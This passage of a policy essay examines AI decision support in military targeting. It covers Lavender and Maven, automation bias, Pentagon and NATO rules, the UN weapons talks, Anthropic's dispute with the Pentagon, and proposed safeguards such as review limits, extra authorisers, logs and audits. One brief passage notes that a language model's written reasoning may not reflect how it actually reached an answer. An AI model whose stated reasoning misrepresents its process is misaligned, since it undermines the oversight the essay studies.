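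The average estimate was about 370 milliseconds when participants chose freely and about 437 when they followed orders. This suggests that obeying made them feel less as though their actions were their own. They also said they felt less responsible.

*Only Giving Orders?* (2018), by Caspar and two colleagues, found that people also had a weaker sense of agency when they told someone else to give a shock than when they gave it themselves. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) compared commanders with people who only passed orders on, and found no difference in their sense of agency, whether a human or a robot gave the shock. In brain scans, regions associated with empathy were less active in both roles than when participants gave the shocks themselves. It is therefore possible that nobody in a long chain of command feels fully responsible for a killing.

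The harm in these experiments was mild, and asking people to estimate a short delay is a very indirect way to measure how responsible they feel. The experiments also didn't test people who approve a machine's recommendation, which is advice rather than an order. But the Israeli officers said they had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, so the comparison is reasonable in their case.

A weaker sense of agency doesn't reduce anyone's legal responsibility, and it may not be inevitable. Caspar and colleagues (2020) found a weaker sense of agency among privates and junior cadets in the Belgian military, but not among senior cadets close to becoming officers. Officer training might explain this difference, although people with a stronger sense of responsibility may also be more likely to complete it.

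## Rules and procedures meant to protect human judgement

The law of war requires an army to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't settle how much of that work a person must do. Some governments have written policies on the question, and diplomats have spent more than ten years discussing a treaty.

### American, British and NATO policies

The best-known policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people sometimes read it that way. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term that depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise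 judgement by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials, who must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons with a human supervisor are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The review can keep a badly tested weapon out of service, but it happens long before any particular strike, so it can't ensure that the officer on duty has time to think.

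The directive also leaves out decision support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If software marks a man as a fighter, an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, and a pilot drops an unguided bomb, the directive doesn't apply to any part of the strike, even though the software influences who dies more than most missile guidance systems do. The memo, which discusses the war in Iran, treats this gap as still open in 2026.

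Some rules do cover decision-support software. American targeting doctrine applies whether or not staff use AI, and under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, personnel are expected to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI system. But neither specifies what an officer must do after receiving a machine's recommendation.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets, and people carefully review each of these targets at every stage of the targeting cycle. The American cycle has six phases, so 1,000 targets a day would require 6,000 reviews. Ten reviewers working ten hours each would have one minute per review. The proposal would protect human judgement only if the Pentagon added many reviewers or accepted fewer targets.

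Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI cover decision support as well as weapons. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". An army could satisfy the responsibility principle by holding an officer accountable for a strike that he barely considered.

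All three policies depend on the word "appropriate". Some flexibility is reasonable, since a crew defending a ship against missiles can't deliberate as long as an officer planning to bomb a house. But the policies could set different requirements for these two cases, and none does. Armies are much more precise about the speed they want. British forces tested a targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025 and presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

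### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that take decisions by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

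The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 kept the 2028 date but dropped the commitment to a treaty. Government experts will spend two years drafting an "international instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and campaigners told the Associated Press that states had merely postponed the problem, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

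If the experts agreed on a text in 2028, they would be closer to a treaty than they are now. But the decision still lets any one state insist that the text be voluntary, the same obstacle that blocked a treaty this year.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The existing duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm do apply to every weapon, so a treaty that only repeated them would achieve little. But states disagree about whether those duties require a person to select or approve each target. A new treaty could settle that question, while voluntary norms could not bind states that disagreed.

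Opponents can also argue that inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. A Patriot battery looks the same in manual and automatic mode, and a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but less so if the treaty bans a whole type of hardware, such as small explosive drones designed to hunt people, because inspectors can look for factories and stockpiles.

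States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign by more than 300 organisations, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They would no longer need Russia's or America's consent, but the treaty would not bind either country. The landmine treaty has still influenced some countries that stayed outside it, partly by making mines harder to buy and harder to defend in public. Autonomous drones may be harder to stigmatise, since armies at war consider them far more important than mines.

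Even a strong treaty might not cover Lavender. The experts' working definition, quoted in Villar's *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, covers a weapon that finds, chooses and attacks its target "without intervention by a human operator". An officer who presses a button after 20 seconds has arguably intervened.

### Proposals to halt AI targeting

A separate UN process deals with military AI more broadly, including decision support. The General Assembly called for informal exchanges on the subject, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 and were not treaty negotiations. Several groups want states to stop using AI to choose targets until there are rules.

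In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, March 2026), the British campaign group Article 36 called on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new international rules exist. The group wants these rules to bar states from basing life-and-death decisions primarily on AI, require them to disclose how they use it and what harm results, and let people refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems.

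The right to refuse would be hard to apply where it matters most. A family in Gaza can't withdraw its phone records from Israeli intelligence, and if an army did honour such requests, fighters would be among the first to make them. Requiring companies not to sell location data or messages to armed forces would be more practical.

In June, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before it could be lifted, states would have to ensure that the speed and scale of operations stay within users' "cognitive capacities" and that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. Unlike a ban on autonomous weapons, these conditions directly address cases where a person approves a target in name only. The group also argues that an army that creates time pressure by choosing a fast method can't use that pressure to excuse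 poor checks.

Supporters of AI targeting would reply that a moratorium could lead to more civilian deaths by taking away tools that find outdated records or warn about a nearby school. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in actual wars. Nobody has published data from real strikes that show these benefits, so it is reasonable to ask armies for evidence before they use these systems to pick people as targets. But the proposals would be stronger if they explicitly exempted software that only looks for reasons to call off a strike.

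A moratorium could also fail because of the word "basis". The IDF already describes its AI systems as "auxiliary tools", so it could say that the officer's decision was the basis for each strike and the software only assisted. To prevent this, the moratorium would have to specify what an officer must know, besides the software's output, before approving a target.

*When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX working with Privacy International, extends the demand to the private sector. The two groups want companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until safeguards exist, and investors to require this of the companies they fund. One company had tried a much narrower refusal a few months earlier.

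### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied Claude for American intelligence analysis and other military work, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the wording, and it refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

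A Pentagon spokesman, quoted by DW, denied any interest in the two uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limits, as the government didn't want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its software could support.

Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, gives the official reasons. An under secretary cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). He also said that an executive had questioned a contractor about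 Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

Two federal courts reached different results:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
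| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reason | No good basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model | Anthropic's control over Claude was a risk whatever its motives |

Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

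The appeals court interpreted a broader law, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts such as sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two decisions conflict less than they appear to.

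On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

A supplier's refusal can protect human judgement because the supplier is outside the chain of command and can refuse a whole category of use, whereas most officers can refuse only one strike. But armed forces have good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw, because a general who has planned an operation around one model can't easily replace it overnight. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but can't reasonably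 keep control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. It is also hard to see why unelected company executives should have the final say on how a country fights.

Contract limits are weak because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. A statute would be more durable than a contract or Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite. If Congress banned a kind of autonomous weapon, an "any lawful use" clause would not permit it.

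Witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that Oliverio reported warned that human approval may not be enough, but their warning has no legal force unless Congress writes it into law. Lawmakers had already provided for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Such tests could show how often a model errs, but they would not ensure that an officer has time to catch the errors.

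### Why a ban on autonomous weapons is not enough

Neither of Anthropic's limits covered software that recommends targets to an officer. During the weeks of the dispute, American forces reportedly used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets in Iran, with people formally approving the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would also have permitted this use.

Villar argues that a limit of this kind wrongly suggests that a human's authorisation is the central safeguard. In her view, people can judge information that a program displays, but a finished target profile leaves out the context they need to judge it. The officer who approves the profile therefore cannot assess whether the person is a lawful target. She thinks armed forces present such systems as an acceptable alternative to "killer robots" so that the public will consider their attacks legitimate.

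Her account of the officer's problem fits the reported practice in Gaza well, but it is too sweeping as a claim about all target recommendations. A system could show the officer a profile together with the intercepted calls and photographs it is based on, and the officer could take an hour to read them. She also offers little evidence that armies adopt these systems to improve their image, and the wish for more targets explains their adoption at least as well.

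A ban on autonomous weapons would still be useful because it would keep a person in the decision who could notice an obvious mistake, refuse to take part in an atrocity or tell others about it. But an army could comply by adding a person to every system to approve its targets, and it would lose almost nothing if that person approved everything. A ban therefore needs to be combined with procedures that make approval more than a formality.

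### What stronger procedures would cost

Several procedures could protect human judgement, but each takes time or staff. The table uses invented figures for an armed force whose software proposes 1,000 targets a day. The force has ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day, for a total of 100 hours.

| Procedure | Work required for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| At least ten minutes of review per target | 167 reviewer-hours |
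| The same review, with an equal number of unmarked people mixed in | 333 reviewer-hours |
| Two hours of drone observation per target | 2,000 flying hours, or about 83 drones in the air around the clock |
| Lists of at most 50 names, with an hour to consider each list | 20 hours of senior officers' time |
| Three extra authorisers who each spend two hours on one large order | 6 hours |
| An audit of 300 names, at two hours each | 600 hours, however long the list is |

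Limiting lists and adding authorisers take far less time than reviewing or observing each target. The audit takes more hours than either kind of review in this example, but an army would not need to repeat it every day. An army in a hurry will be tempted to adopt only the quickest procedures, which can't establish whether a particular man is a fighter.

### Minimum time and a first answer

A minimum review time is meant to keep reviewers from rushing. With a ten-minute minimum, the ten reviewers could handle at most 600 targets a day, so the army would have to add reviewers or strike fewer targets. The rule would need exceptions for incoming missiles and troops under fire. It could easily become a formality, since a reviewer can open a file, look away and click "approve" when the timer runs out. American targeting doctrine sets no such minimum, and the Israeli officers who described their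 work did not mention one.

A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would be harder to evade. Air traffic managers similarly delay flights when a sector would otherwise receive more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Under a limit of 60 targets per shift, a reviewer would gain nothing by rushing, because no more files would arrive. A commander who wanted more strikes would need more reviewers. The limit would become a formality if the commander filled those posts with untrained staff or raised the number whenever the war intensified.

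Automation bias calls for a different measure, in which the reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's. Some breast-screening programmes work this way, with two radiologists reading each scan separately. In targeting, however, the reviewer can usually guess the machine's answer. If the software sends only the files of men it has marked as fighters, the reviewer knows its answer as soon as a file arrives.

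To hide the recommendation, staff would have to mix in files on people whom the software had not marked. Adding one such file for every marked man would double the work. Comparing the reviewers' answers for the two groups would also test the evidence in the files. If a reviewer calls 90% of the marked men fighters but also 80% of the others, that evidence barely distinguishes between the groups. The drawback is that the army would have to compile files on people nobody suspects and would need a reliable way to stop a mistaken approval from becoming a strike.

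A reviewer's first answer also has to affect the decision. Participants in the drone experiment gave a first answer but usually changed it when the robot disagreed. An army could send disagreements to a second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the machine. If the first reviewer and the machine disagreed about 100 of 1,000 targets, second reviews of ten minutes each would add about 17 hours of work. The second review would become a formality if superiors treated disagreements as delays and blamed reviewers for them.

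### Sources that could contradict the machine

More time and a first answer don't help if everyone reads the same false record, as in Minab. An army could require a second source before it attacks a person's home or a building that civilians may use. This is already routine for some targets. It is also the most expensive procedure in the table, because keeping 83 drones in the air at once requires many more on the ground, along with crews and analysts. For fixed sites, a recent satellite photograph is much cheaper.

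Staff could satisfy the rule on paper by citing two databases that copied the same report. To prevent this, the file should record where each piece of evidence originally came from and when someone collected it. Software could then count a copied report only once.

Armed forces could also give target records an expiry date, after which the system would block the target until someone checked it. Staff in the Minab case reportedly ignored alerts about old intelligence, and a block would have been harder to ignore. Commanders would want to be able to override the block in an emergency. If they overrode it routinely, it would be no better than the alerts, so armed forces should report the number of overrides to someone outside the command.

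A person assigned to argue against the strike could be a further check. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm provided for "red teams" to challenge assumptions about targets, but Hegseth later cut the staff who did this work. One challenger could examine only a few targets a day in depth. The role would achieve little if the challenger saw only the targeting staff's file or depended on the same commander for promotion.

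### Limits on lists and large strikes

A limit on how many names an officer can approve at once would prevent one signature from covering thousands of people. With a limit of 50, the 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak would have required 740 approvals. An officer could still sign 740 lists without reading them, so each officer would also need a daily maximum. Both limits should count people covered by a rule, or a commander could avoid them by approving "all members of the group" instead of a list.

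During the Obama years, American officials discussed terrorism suspects individually, which came close to a limit of one name at a time. That process suited a campaign with few targets. In a large war, an army might fairly object that it can't consider every enemy soldier by name. But the limit could apply only to people whom software has marked as targets at home, who need this protection more than uniformed troops on a battlefield.

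Requiring several people to authorise large strikes guards against a leader needing very few people's consent. A few hours' delay matters little in a planned attack on hundreds of people. If three authorisers would each independently refuse an unlawful order 30% of the time, at least one would refuse in 66% of cases. The protection is weaker if the leader can choose or replace the authorisers, so they should include people he can't easily dismiss, such as judges or legislators.

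Nuclear forces use a version of this rule. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, so neither can launch it alone, but the president can give the order without anyone else's agreement. Protecting against the danger of a single leader requires extra authorisers at the top of the chain of command as well as the bottom.

A better model is the "red card holder" used in several American-led air campaigns, an officer from each allied country who can refuse to let that country's aircraft take part in a strike. These officers answer to their own governments, so the coalition commander can't dismiss them. But the commander can often give the target to another country's aircraft, so an authoriser for large strikes would need the power to stop the attack itself.

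If a rule requires several authorisers for any strike on more than 50 people, a leader could get around it by ordering many strikes on 49. The threshold should therefore apply to the total number of people targeted under related orders over several days. Weapons control systems could enforce the rule by requiring a digital key from each authoriser, but anyone able to rewrite the software could remove that requirement, so someone other than the leader would have to control updates.

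### Logs and audits

Logs make it easier to tell afterwards whether an officer exercised real judgement or gave only nominal approval. They take almost no time during a strike because software can record which documents an officer opened, for how long, and whether the officer changed an answer after seeing the recommendation. Most targeting software probably records some of this already. A log that contains only a name and the time of approval is much less useful.

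Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want AI systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning. This could help with language models if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which is not guaranteed. It wouldn't help with a program like Lavender, which turns data into a score without writing any reasoning. Investigators instead need the program's training data, its threshold and the features behind each score.

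Naming one accountable person for each engagement makes it harder to shift blame, but that person will often be the junior officer who pressed the button. The engagement log should therefore also show who set the threshold for identifying targets, the target quota and the number of minutes allowed per target.

Audits check whether the whole process works. In the invented example of 600,000 men, an auditor who checked 300 random names from the list made with the looser threshold would find about 112 who were not fighters. If all 300 came from the names that the looser threshold added, about 265 would not be fighters. A sample of the whole list can hide this higher error rate, so auditors should sample low-scoring names separately and repeat the audit after every change to the threshold.

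In the best-known audit of an AI targeting system, Israeli staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names, and the army then reportedly used the result as a reason to stop examining each person. An audit should instead provide grounds for withdrawing permission to use a system's list. Factories often reject a whole batch when a sample contains too many defects, and an army could likewise suspend a list if more than a set number of sampled names were wrong. Commanders would have to choose that number before they saw the result.

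Auditors can also test the reviewers. Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. Armed forces could add false targets in the same way, which would give reviewers a reason to stay alert even when real errors are rare. In live operations this would be dangerous unless the system reliably removed each false target before anyone could attack it, so it would be safer to start with training exercises.

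None of these records will restrain a commander if only that commander's staff can read them. The Pentagon, for example, did not release its findings on Minab even when lawmakers demanded them. Much of the detail in such records has to stay secret during a war, but legislators or inspectors with security clearance could see it, and governments could publish totals such as the number of refusals, overrides and mistaken strikes.
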